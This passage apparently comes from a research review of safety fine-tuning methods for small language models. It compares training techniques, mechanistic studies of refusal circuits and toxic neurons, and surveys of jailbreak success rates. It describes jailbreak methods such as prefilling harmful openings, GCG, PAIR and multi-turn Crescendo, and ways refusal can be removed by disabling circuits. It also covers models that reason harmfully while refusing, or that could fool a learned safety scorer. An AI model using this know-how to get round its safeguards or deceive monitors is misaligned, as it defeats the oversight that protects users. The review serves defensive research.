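
A better-matched experiment covers SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on one small model. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason about a request before answering it. Their method, TARS, has two stages:

1. Light SFT teaches the model the reasoning format. The data are about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts.
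2. GRPO trains the model on 2,000 further prompts, with eight sampled responses to each. The prompts are a mixture of harmful requests, ordinary ones and harmless ones that look harmful.

For harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer in several categories of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. For harmless prompts, a general reward model scores helpfulness. A response that breaks the reasoning format gets a reward of 0. The 0.1 threshold gives all clearly safe answers the same reward, which stops GRPO from magnifying meaningless differences between them.

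Kim and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. They matched the computing time and used the same prompts:

- SFT on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt.
- DPO with an added SFT term, on four pairs per prompt ranked by the same rewards.
- Reinforcement learning without reasoning in either stage.

Each alternative was trained separately on five data mixtures, with between 10 and 90 per cent harmful prompts. This gives a curve for each method, showing how much over-refusal accompanies a given level of safety. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing single models, since any method can look safer if its training data contain more refusals. The safety score is an average across four kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench, and XSTest measures over-refusal.

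TARS had the best curve, and reinforcement learning without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning. Increasing the share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement-learning models safer but more likely to refuse, while the SFT and DPO models hardly changed. The figures below compare SFT and TARS, both with reasoning, when half the prompts were harmful. The ASRs come from Kim and colleagues' defence rates and cover only responses that completed the reasoning format.

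| Attack | Training | Responses with the format complete | ASR in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | SFT | 91.9% | 17.3% |
| GCG | TARS | 68.7% | 7.2% |
| PAIR | SFT | 94.8% | 27.0% |
| PAIR | TARS | 99.9% | 5.6% |

GCG often disrupts the response format, especially in TARS. Including the disrupted responses raises GCG's attack success rate against TARS to about 10 per cent, still below the 18 per cent against SFT. Reinforcement learning without reasoning resisted PAIR better than SFT with reasoning did, but resisted GCG less well, so a developer who tested only one of these attacks could choose the technique that is weaker against the other.

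GRPO's gain over SFT may not come from AI feedback alone, because SFT imitates DeepSeek-R1's answers while GRPO reinforces the small model's own. If DeepSeek-R1 answered some of the harmful prompts harmfully, SFT would teach those answers too, and adding harmful prompts to the mixture would do little for safety. The experiment lacks a comparison with SFT on the small model's own highest-scoring answers. The comparison between GRPO and DPO is better controlled because both methods use the same rewards, so a better judge cannot explain the gap between them.

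The stages also affect each other. After the first round of SFT, the model refused much less but was only slightly safer, and reinforcement learning produced most of the safety gain. When Kim and colleagues doubled the number of SFT epochs and roughly tripled the learning rate, the later reinforcement learning gave a worse trade-off. This model wrote less varied answers, so GRPO had fewer differences between them to learn from. SFT can therefore reduce the contribution of AI feedback before SFT itself has removed most of the harmful answers.

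The choice of prompts still matters under reinforcement learning. When trained on harmful prompts alone, the model soon reached the maximum reward, gave very short responses, and refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Each run took 5 to 10 hours on four GPUs, so a university laboratory could run even an eight-arm experiment with three runs per arm.

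### Fixed answers or the model's current ones

The SFT arm in TARS was trained on another model's answers, so it could not isolate the effect of training on the small model's own answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Consistency training relies on the fact that many models refuse a plain harmful request but answer the same request in a jailbreak. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the plain version of the flatmate question. The copy being trained, the student, receives the version with the retired detective and is trained to respond as the teacher does.

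In the SFT version, the teacher writes refusals before training begins, and the student learns to imitate them in response to the jailbreak. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own response to the jailbreak at every step. The teacher then computes how probable each of those tokens would be after the plain request. Training lowers the average of this difference:

δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | jailbreak, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | plain request, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

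If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the difference in log-probability is ln 35 ≈ 3.6, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student writes "I", with a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gives that token 0.95, the difference is about −1.6, and training makes it more likely. The teacher therefore provides AI feedback on every token, without a separate judge. Han and colleagues call the two prompts a contrastive pair, but the loss has no rejected response.

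The comparison of SFT and on-policy training used three models, trained on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench with jailbreak versions and tested on 100 others. Before training, the jailbreaks succeeded on 32 per cent of requests against Qwen3-4B, 38 per cent against Qwen3-8B and 36 per cent against the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss. These rates fell to 0, 4 and 0 per cent respectively after SFT, and to 0, 0 and 1 per cent after on-policy training. The two methods performed equally well on this test.

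The methods differed only when the attacker could adapt. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write jailbreaks against each defended model in turn. It succeeded on about 12 per cent of requests against the 4-billion-parameter model after SFT, and on none after on-policy training. For the 8-billion-parameter model the figures were 4 and 1 per cent, and for gpt-oss the methods were roughly equal. The paper's summary figures are inconsistent. Its results section gives an average attack success rate of 5 per cent after SFT, its abstract gives an average defence rate of 87 per cent, and its introduction gives an attack success rate of 87 per cent. Only the first figure agrees with the detailed results, so the advantage of on-policy training is real but modest.

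The difference in side effects may matter more. After SFT on jailbreaks, gpt-oss scored below 10 per cent on three tests of general ability, while on-policy training preserved much of that ability. SFT also made it refuse many more harmless requests. These results don't show that SFT would do the same damage to the 4-billion-parameter model.

Han and colleagues kept the number of responses per prompt comparable, but on-policy training takes more computing time because the student generates new responses at every step. They did not include DPO or reinforcement learning with a safety reward. The method also needs a teacher that already refuses plain harmful requests. Many small models don't, so they would first need training on safe instruction pairs, and the teacher would then pass on any needless refusals it learned from those pairs.

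### Contrast and AI feedback in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, tested whether AI judges could replace human labels in preference training. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. These models might already have had safety training, so the researchers first removed any such training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. General ability changed by about 1 per cent on average.

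Their method, Self-MOA, then repeats a loop up to 15 times:

1. One helper model writes variations on 1,000 harmful prompts, and another disguises their purpose, for example as research for a novel.
2. The target model writes several responses to each disguised prompt.
3. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scores their safety. UltraLM, with 13 billion, scores their helpfulness.
4. The prompts that drew harmful and helpful answers become material for the next attacks.
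5. The researchers pair more helpful responses with less helpful ones. Once about 1,000 pairs have accumulated, they train the target model on them and start collecting again.

The four models went through five to eight rounds of this training. Because the current models generate the attacks and responses, each round's data reflect the weaknesses the target model still has.

The training uses MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives. The more helpful response is always the preferred one, and the safety scores enter as a margin:

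L = −log σ( β · [D − 0.99 · Δs] )

Here D is the gap from the DPO formula, and Δs is the safety score of the more helpful response minus that of the other. Safety has a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01. Despite the high weight on safety, training makes the more helpful response relatively more likely even when it is the harmful one. This is because differentiating the formula gives a push of β · σ(−β[D − 0.99 · Δs]), which is always positive. The margin, 0.99 · Δs, only changes the strength of the push.

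In the original MODPO formula, dividing by the helpfulness weight makes the margin 100 times as large. With β = 0.1 and safety scores that differ by 1, the factor σ at the start of training is then 0.99995 if the more helpful response is also the safer one and 0.00005 if it is not, so pairs of the second kind hardly count. Saha and colleagues removed the division because it caused large gradients. Without it, the factors are 0.52 and 0.48, so both kinds of pairs count almost equally. If their code follows the printed formula, most of the safety gain must therefore come from pairs in which the judge rated the safer response more helpful. This is possible because, for the flatmate question, a refusal that suggests talking to her could score higher than a vague harmful answer. The helpfulness judge may then influence safety more than one would expect from the safety weight of 0.99.

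For comparison, Saha and colleagues trained the same four models with MODPO on PKU-RLHF, a fixed collection of around 70,000 human-labelled examples. Self-MOA used between a sixth and an eleventh as much data. The table gives Self-MOA's results as relative changes in average scores from evaluator models, not as ASRs.

| Test | Safety, compared with the reset models | Safety, compared with human-labelled data | Helpfulness, compared with human-labelled data |
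|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of harmful prompts | 41.2% better | 17.1% better | 6.75% worse |
| SALAD-Bench, about 26,500 prompts | 35.0% better | 12.3% better | 7.5% better |

On two sets with 150 harmless prompts, Self-MOA lowered the helpfulness score by 4.1 per cent relative to the reset models, and the human-labelled data lowered it by 4.8 per cent. Either refusals or worse answers could lower the score, and Saha and colleagues do not separate the two, so the extent of over-refusal is unknown.

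The final tests used different evaluator models from the judges used in training, a sensible precaution. Saha and colleagues also had people rate responses to 30 prompts per model, with one person rating each response. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Model | Reset | Self-MOA | Human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.10 | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.97 | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.43 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
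| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.77 | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Self-MOA scored 7.94 per cent higher on average than training on human-labelled data, but the whole advantage comes from Gemma 2, which the human-labelled data barely improved. Saha and colleagues present the average as confirmation that Self-MOA is superior. Over the other three models, however, Self-MOA averaged 3.60 and the human-labelled data 3.61, and on two of them people judged the versions trained on human-labelled data safer. AI feedback thus roughly matched human labels with much less data, which is still useful to developers who cannot pay annotators.

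The result doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with judge models, because Self-MOA also used different prompts, took its responses from the current model and trained in stages. Repeating the training after having people relabel its pairs would show how much the labels matter. There was also no SFT arm, so it's unknown how much Self-MOA adds on top of safe instruction pairs. Saha and colleagues warn that the gains reflect safety as the evaluators define it, and that results may differ for models that keep their earlier safety training, which are the kind most developers start from.

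### A contrastive loss that supplies the reward

Self-MOA's judges only read text. In *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the techniques more closely by using a contrastive loss on representations to build part of the reinforcement learning reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Models like these sometimes work out harmful details in their reasoning and then refuse in the final answer, which leaves the details available to anyone who can read the reasoning.

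CRAFT starts with reasoning texts labelled safe, unsafe, or "rethink" for cases in between. A small added network converts the model's vector for the last reasoning token into a unit-length vector z. Contrastive training groups the vectors of safe texts around one centre and those of unsafe texts around another, with "rethink" texts between them. It also pulls together the vectors of two paraphrases of the same text, so that wording matters less than content. A scoring network then learns to use z to estimate the probability p that the reasoning is safe.

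GRPO follows, with a weighted sum of three rewards:

- The representation reward rises as z moves towards the safe centre and away from the unsafe one. Closeness to the intermediate centre also earns some reward.
- The text reward is 2P − 1, where P is the probability, based on a StrongREJECT score, that the final answer is safe.
- The consistency reward is 1 − |p − P|.

Suppose the model's reasoning plans how to get into the flatmate's phone but its answer is a refusal, so that p = 0.2 and P = 0.9. The text reward is 0.8, nearly its maximum, but the consistency reward is only 0.3. If the reasoning were safe too, with p = 0.9, the consistency reward would be 1. The consistency reward is not enough on its own, because it is also 1 when the reasoning and the answer are both harmful, with p and P both at 0.1. The text reward is needed to penalise that case, where it is −0.8.

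Luo and colleagues prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that GRPO with the consistency reward cannot settle on a model that reasons unsafely and answers safely. The proof depends on p remaining a good measure of unsafe reasoning during training. The model could learn to produce vectors that the scoring network rates as safe while the written reasoning stays harmful, just as a model can learn to write harmful answers that a text judge misses. Human labels on the written reasoning would check for this directly.

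Luo and colleagues report that, averaged over the two models, their method improved the safety of the reasoning by 82.1 per cent, the safety of the final answers by 89.6 per cent and performance by 8.0 per cent, relative to the starting models. These figures combine the effects of the contrastive stage and reinforcement learning. Researchers could measure the contrastive stage's contribution by comparing the full method with GRPO on the text reward alone, using the same prompts and number of samples. Testing SFT on safe reasoning, both alone and before each of these two methods, would show whether the contrastive stage still helps a model that has already learned from safe examples.

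## Studies of what changes inside the model

The ASR measures only what a model writes, not why. Two models may refuse the flatmate question equally often, even though one responds to the invasion of the flatmate's privacy and the other to the words "private messages". To tell such cases apart, researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after safety fine-tuning. They then change some of those weights or activations and check whether the model's answers change too.

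A difference between the fine-tuned model and the original may be a side effect, so researchers need to test whether it causes the new behaviour. For example, a neuron could become more active whenever the model apologises without causing the apology. Ablation tests this by setting the neuron's output to zero. If refusals disappear, they depended on that neuron. Activation patching copies the neuron's activation from the fine-tuned model into the original and measures how much of the new behaviour appears. Both tests need a control with randomly chosen neurons, because any large enough intervention can damage a model.

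Most of these studies examine the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in each layer. It adds its output to a running vector x that passes through the whole network:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Neuron i responds to inputs that line up with its key vector kᵢ and adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by the activation mᵢ. Because the function f is fixed, training can silence a neuron either by changing its vectors or by changing the input x that reaches it.

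### Toxic neurons that DPO leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium, a pre-trained model with 355 million parameters. They looked at toxic text, such as insults, rather than compliance with harmful requests. They first trained a probe, a single vector that separates toxic from non-toxic comments by their activations, and it classified 94 per cent correctly. Some neurons had value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe, and these neurons made swear words more likely.

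DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted x, the input to the toxic neurons, so that it activated them less. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the score rose to 0.458, while the model's general language quality stayed the same. They conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic capability without removing it. They also suspect that the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the changes small and spread out.

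A follow-up that Lee co-authored, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrects part of this account. In each of four pre-trained models, the researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | With only the toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
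| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |

Most of DPO's effect came from slight shifts across all MLP neurons. About half of the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, with a small net reduction. When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity, they reproduced 94 per cent of DPO's effect in Gemma and 85 per cent in Llama, and exceeded it in the other two models. The patch can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity.

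The two results are compatible because amplifying seven neurons can make GPT-2 toxic even though reducing the activity of such neurons accounts for only a small part of how DPO made it less toxic. Amplifying the same seven in the original GPT-2 would show whether the intervention undoes DPO or makes any version of the model more toxic. Neither team trained a model with SFT, so the bypass may not be specific to contrastive training.

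### Imitation, contrast and unlearning in one network

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared the losses in an early and tightly controlled experiment. They trained networks with about 3 million parameters on an artificial language. Each input combined operations with material to apply them to, and whether it counted as harmful depended only on the combination. For example, designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The correct response to every harmful input was the same "null" token, which stood for a refusal.

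The researchers then applied SFT, DPO and unlearning. Their unlearning loss raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, as DPO does, but without a reference model. All three methods changed the weights in a similar way. The change, ΔW = W_after − W_before, had a strong effect on harmful inputs and almost none on harmless ones. Its output pointed in directions that the original weights had hardly used.

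In a simplified version with one direction, ΔW = s · uvᵀ, the update changes the layer's output by s · (v · a) along u for an input with activation vector a. Suppose s = 2, and v · a is 0.9 for the flatmate question and 0.05 for the harmless question about protecting one's own messages. The output then moves by 1.8 for the harmful question and 0.1 for the harmless one, and a large movement along u can trigger a refusal through later layers.

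It is not very surprising by itself that the change falls mostly in unused directions. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so its original weights can use at most 192 of the 768 output dimensions, and even a random change would fall mostly outside them. The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is better evidence, because instruction tuning's changes stayed much closer to the directions already in use.

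After training, the activations of harmful and harmless inputs formed two clusters, especially in the deeper layers. Representation losses such as the triplet loss train for this separation directly, but here it came from losses on the output alone. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more widely than SFT did. To test whether the weight change from fine-tuning (ΔW) caused the refusals, Jain and colleagues added different multiples of it to the original weights. Larger multiples strengthened refusal and left behaviour on harmless inputs almost unchanged. Adding more than the full ΔW made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks. SFT had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough, so part of the advantage of contrastive learning may be that it moves them further.

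The table shows how accurately each model still carried out harmful instructions after training at the higher of two learning rates.

| Training | Plain harmful input | Harmful and harmless operations combined | Harmful and harmless material combined | Operation absent from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

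These figures can be used to rank the methods, but they may not be ordinary attack success rates. The SFT model also scored 99.8 per cent for producing the null token, which counts as a refusal, on plain harmful inputs. If 99.8 per cent of its outputs were refusals, 51.6 per cent of those same outputs cannot have been compliant.

Contrast helped a lot when an attack combined two operations but hardly at all in the last column, where the attack used a new symbol for an operation already covered in the safety data, much as a translated request keeps its meaning. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of harmless inputs, so ΔW barely acted on them. In the simplified example, if the jailbreak with the retired detective has v · a = 0.1, the output moves by only 0.2 and the refusal signal never appears.

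Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B when they compared the pre-trained models with Meta's chat versions. The chat versions had gone through all of Meta's training after pre-training, so the comparison supports the clustering result but can't be used to rank SFT, DPO and unlearning in real models.

### Refusal circuits in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

In *SafeEvo* (October 2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues looked for the source of refusal by searching for a "refusal circuit", a small set of MLP neurons that produces refusals when every other MLP neuron is off. The search learns an on-off switch for each neuron, with three objectives: the model should refuse when only the selected neurons are on, it should comply when only the remaining ones are on, and the selection should be small. The resulting circuits contained less than 1 per cent of the neurons.

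Llama 3 8B already had such a circuit after pre-training alone, when it refused 55 per cent of harmful HarmBench prompts. Switching the circuit off ended these refusals and raised the ASR from 48.4 to 91.2 per cent, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 49.1 per cent. The evidence for Qwen2.5 7B is weaker because switching off random neurons also raised its ASR substantially, from 32.7 to 64.2 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent when the circuit was switched off. General damage could therefore explain over half of the increase.

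In a further test, the circuits on their own refused every harmful prompt, but the test included no harmless prompts, so a circuit that refused everything would have got the same score. The circuits are also not unique, since independent searches of the same model found circuits that shared, on average, only 26 per cent of their combined neurons.

Yu and colleagues also followed one circuit in Llama through SFT. The overlap between the circuits found at successive checkpoints fell gradually from 98 to 78 per cent, and they suggest that such drift could affect weights that serve other abilities. But each search started from the previous circuit, which makes a high overlap likely, and the search may have caused some of the drift.

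They then trained the models in three ways: with ordinary LoRA, with updates only to the circuit, and with updates to the same number of random neurons. For each model, the first two columns show attack success rates on HarmBench and on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, and the third shows refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Training | Llama: HarmBench | Llama: XSTest harmful | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: HarmBench | Qwen: XSTest harmful | Qwen: over-refusal |
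|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 64.5% | 0.8% | 34.0% | 61.5% | 5.2% |
| SFT, ordinary LoRA | 17.0% | 50.5% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| SFT, random neurons | 18.9% | not reported | 2.8% | 20.8% | not reported | 5.6% |
| SFT, circuit | 5.7% | 62.0% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% | 6.8% |
| DPO, ordinary LoRA | 17.0% | 53.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| DPO, random neurons | 6.9% | not reported | 3.6% | 0.0% | not reported | 8.0% |
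| DPO, circuit | 0.6% | 48.5% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 17.6% |

After SFT on the circuit, Llama did very well on HarmBench and over-refusal, but its ASR on XSTest's harmful prompts, which resemble harmless ones, fell by only 2.5 points. The model had learned to refuse requests like those in HarmBench but still answered most of the less obvious ones. DPO on the circuit did better on these prompts, but the two losses used different datasets, so the data could explain the difference.

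The choice of neurons matters in some cases. Over four training runs per model, updating the circuit gave Llama an average HarmBench ASR of 5.5 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent for updating random neurons. The figures for Qwen were 11.3 and 19.8 per cent. Under DPO, however, random neurons gave Qwen the same HarmBench ASR as the circuit with less than half the over-refusal. Updating random neurons also kept over-refusal low on Llama. Low over-refusal may therefore come largely from updating few weights, whichever they are, because learning to refuse one request then has fewer ways to change the answer to another.

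### Safety in the first few tokens

A change can also be small in that it affects only the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the token probabilities of pre-trained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each position in harmful answers. The two versions of each model differed mostly in the first few tokens. After a harmful opening, the chat version continued much as the pre-trained one would.

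Starting a pre-trained model's answer with a refusal is nearly enough to make the model safe. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Starting the answer with harmful text makes the safety-trained chat model less safe. Its attack success rate was 42.1 per cent when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 per cent when they supplied forty. This weakness matters particularly for small models, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can set the opening of its answers.

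Qi and colleagues attribute models' failure to recover from a harmful opening to the training data. People writing safe instruction pairs would not write a response that starts explaining how to get into a flatmate's phone and then refuses, so SFT never teaches a model to recover. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never samples a harmful opening, so the reward has nothing to correct.

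DPO does train on whole harmful answers, so its shallow training needs another explanation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive one from the formulas in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Under SFT, the update for a token shrinks as the model predicts it better, so most of the learning happens at the opening of a refusal. Predictable later tokens also produce small updates in DPO, in both the refusal and the harmful answer. The derivation assumes that these tokens are almost certain, but they treat measured probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the update is still considerable, so the formulas explain a tendency towards shallow training but do not show that it is unavoidable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and treats the concentration on early tokens as inherent to SFT, DPO and reinforcement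 learning from human feedback.

The experiments support the weaker claim that a model can learn by imitation to refuse partway through a harmful answer, if its training examples do so. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve helpfulness. The attack success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent when the attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent when the attacker supplied forty. On GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the request and that they had not trained against, it fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Some of the gain could come from extra safety training of any kind, which could be measured by training a comparison model on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals.

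Contrastive training can also suppress unsafe answers beyond their opening tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. Since the two ratios are similar, staging seems to have strengthened suppression throughout the answer rather than shifting it towards later tokens.

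A model that fails to stop partway through a harmful answer can still represent the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers and examined the activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the text got longer. Shallow training fails to connect this information to a refusal.

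### Does a small change give weak protection?

Many researchers conclude from results like these that safety training is fragile. They argue that harmful capabilities survive training and only a small change keeps them out of the model's answers, so a prompt that avoids the change, or later fine-tuning that reverses it, will bring the harmful answers back. Lee and colleagues offer this as an explanation of jailbreaks, based on their GPT-2 results.

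The inference also requires that attackers can easily avoid the change. In the simplified example, protection on a new prompt depends on v · a. One small change covers every wording if v responds to a feature that the network computes for any attempt to spy on someone. But if v responds only to the phrase "private messages", even a change ten times larger won't catch a request about "her chats". Pre-training may well provide the more general kind of feature, since pre-trained models already refuse some harmful requests.

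How fragile safety fine-tuning is also depends on the attack. The GPT-2 researchers restored toxicity by editing weights, which someone who can only type prompts cannot do. Supplying the start of an answer requires control over generation but no weight editing. It worked on about half of the requests, so the criticism that fine-tuning is fragile is well founded for that attack.

In *SafeEvo*'s rough test, the number of updated weights did not predict how far protection extended. On HarmBench, Llama was safer after circuit updates than after ordinary LoRA, with both SFT and DPO. On XSTest's harmful prompts, all three models tested were safer with ordinary LoRA when trained with SFT, but two of the three were safer with circuit updates when trained with DPO.

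*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) builds a defence on an early change. The model first assesses the request and commits to a decision, which then controls the reply. When the researchers overwrote that decision, replies became safer or less safe accordingly. This confirms that the decision has the intended effect, but also makes the decision an obvious target for attacks. The researchers report that training also made the reply itself more resistant, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on the opening.

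### From activations to new prompts

A cluster or circuit describes the model's behaviour on the prompts that researchers used to find it. A plot of plain harmful requests does not show where a request in cipher will fall. Researchers would have to run the model on that request, and they could then read its answer instead of using the plot. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so their explanation of why those attacks worked does not show what share of new attacks will succeed.

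Ablation has a similar limit. It can show that a model needed certain neurons to refuse 159 HarmBench prompts, but a network has many overlapping circuits, so other neurons may produce refusals for other requests. A probe can also detect harm in activations that do not affect what the model writes, as the partly written answers show.

There is even less evidence about small models trained with AI feedback. Gemma 2 2B is the only recent model below 5 billion parameters in these experiments, and its training concerned toxic text. None of the controlled comparisons includes reinforcement learning with a judge model, so they cannot show whether this method changes a network differently from SFT or DPO.

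Researchers could learn more about how a model handles new prompts by using internal measurements to make predictions. They could find v from plain harmful requests, compute v · a for a kind of jailbreak used neither in training nor in finding v, and, before the model writes anything, predict which of these jailbreaks it will refuse. Repeating this test on the same 3-billion-parameter model after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning would show whether any of the three had tied refusal to a more general feature.

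## Surveys and developers' reports on released small models

Most people who run a small model use it with whatever safety training its developer gave it. Surveys of released models measure how often that training fails. The reasons for the failures are harder to find because developers vary the data, model size and training methods all at once.

In the largest survey, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang and colleagues tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave each model 70 harmful questions, first in plain form and then under 11 kinds of jailbreak, and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. Across these 12 tests, 36 models (61.0 per cent) had an average attack success rate above 40 per cent. On the plain questions alone, 22 models (37.3 per cent) gave harmful answers more than half the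 time.

The Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and MiniCPM families did best, along with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 10.0 per cent of the plain questions, compared with 71.4 per cent for the final version of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Models failed most often on topics such as government decisions, illegal activity and economic harm, and least often on health advice, although each topic had only five questions.

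Some of the variation has little to do with safety training. MobiLlama 1B gave harmful answers to 64.3 per cent of the plain questions but to only 8.6 per cent under Crescendo, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns. Wang and colleagues found that model families with this pattern often gave irrelevant answers to complicated prompts, so the models had probably lost track of the request. Even successful attacks on weak models often produced little of use. In the harmful answers of Dolly, a model with about 3 billion parameters, roughly 80 per cent of three-token sequences were repeats.

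### Size within a family

The table shows the same survey's results for several sizes of one model. SimpleAdaptive is a jailbreak that places the question in an elaborate template and adds a suffix found by random search. The survey included the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | ASR, plain questions | ASR, SimpleAdaptive | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
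| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 12 billion | 18.6% | 94.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 22.9% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 21.4% | 47.1% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 27.1% | 88.6% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 billion | 12.9% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
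| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 22.9% | 92.9% | 38.8% |

The larger StableLM gave harmful answers to 13 of the 70 plain questions, compared with 53 for the smaller one. Size may not explain all of this gap. Zephyr, another StableLM 2 model with 1.6 billion parameters, failed on 43 questions, and an older StableLM with 3 billion failed on 21. Differences in fine-tuning probably explain part of these results.

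SimpleAdaptive worked better on the larger model in every family in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the attacker's instructions. The smallest Gemma had the lowest average ASR of all 59 models, perhaps because it could not interpret the template.

Across the whole survey, model size had almost no correlation with average ASR (rank correlation +0.11). Correlations with general ability, measured by MMLU, were stronger. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have lower ASR on plain questions (−0.71) but higher ASR under SimpleAdaptive (+0.55). The 59 models are not independent, though. Twelve are Qwen models and seven are versions of TinyLlama, so these correlations partly reflect the practices of a few developers.

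In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) also tested Qwen3 at several sizes. With its reasoning mode off, the share of unsafe answers fell from 47.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 31.7 per cent at 1.7 billion and 16.4 per cent at 4 billion, then rose to 18.3 per cent at 8 billion. The two larger models ran at 4-bit precision and the two smaller at 16-bit, so size was not the only difference. Still, both sets of results suggest that extra parameters help most with plain requests in the smallest models.

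### Two further surveys

*Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 small models and three with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of plain harmful requests and five jailbreaks, with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge. The table compares its results with the larger survey's for models that appear in both. The two jailbreak averages cover different attacks, and the larger survey's average also includes plain questions.

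| Model | Plain requests, Wang and colleagues | Plain requests, Yi and colleagues | Average, Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak average, Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 2.0% | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 4.7% | 39.3% | 23.5% |
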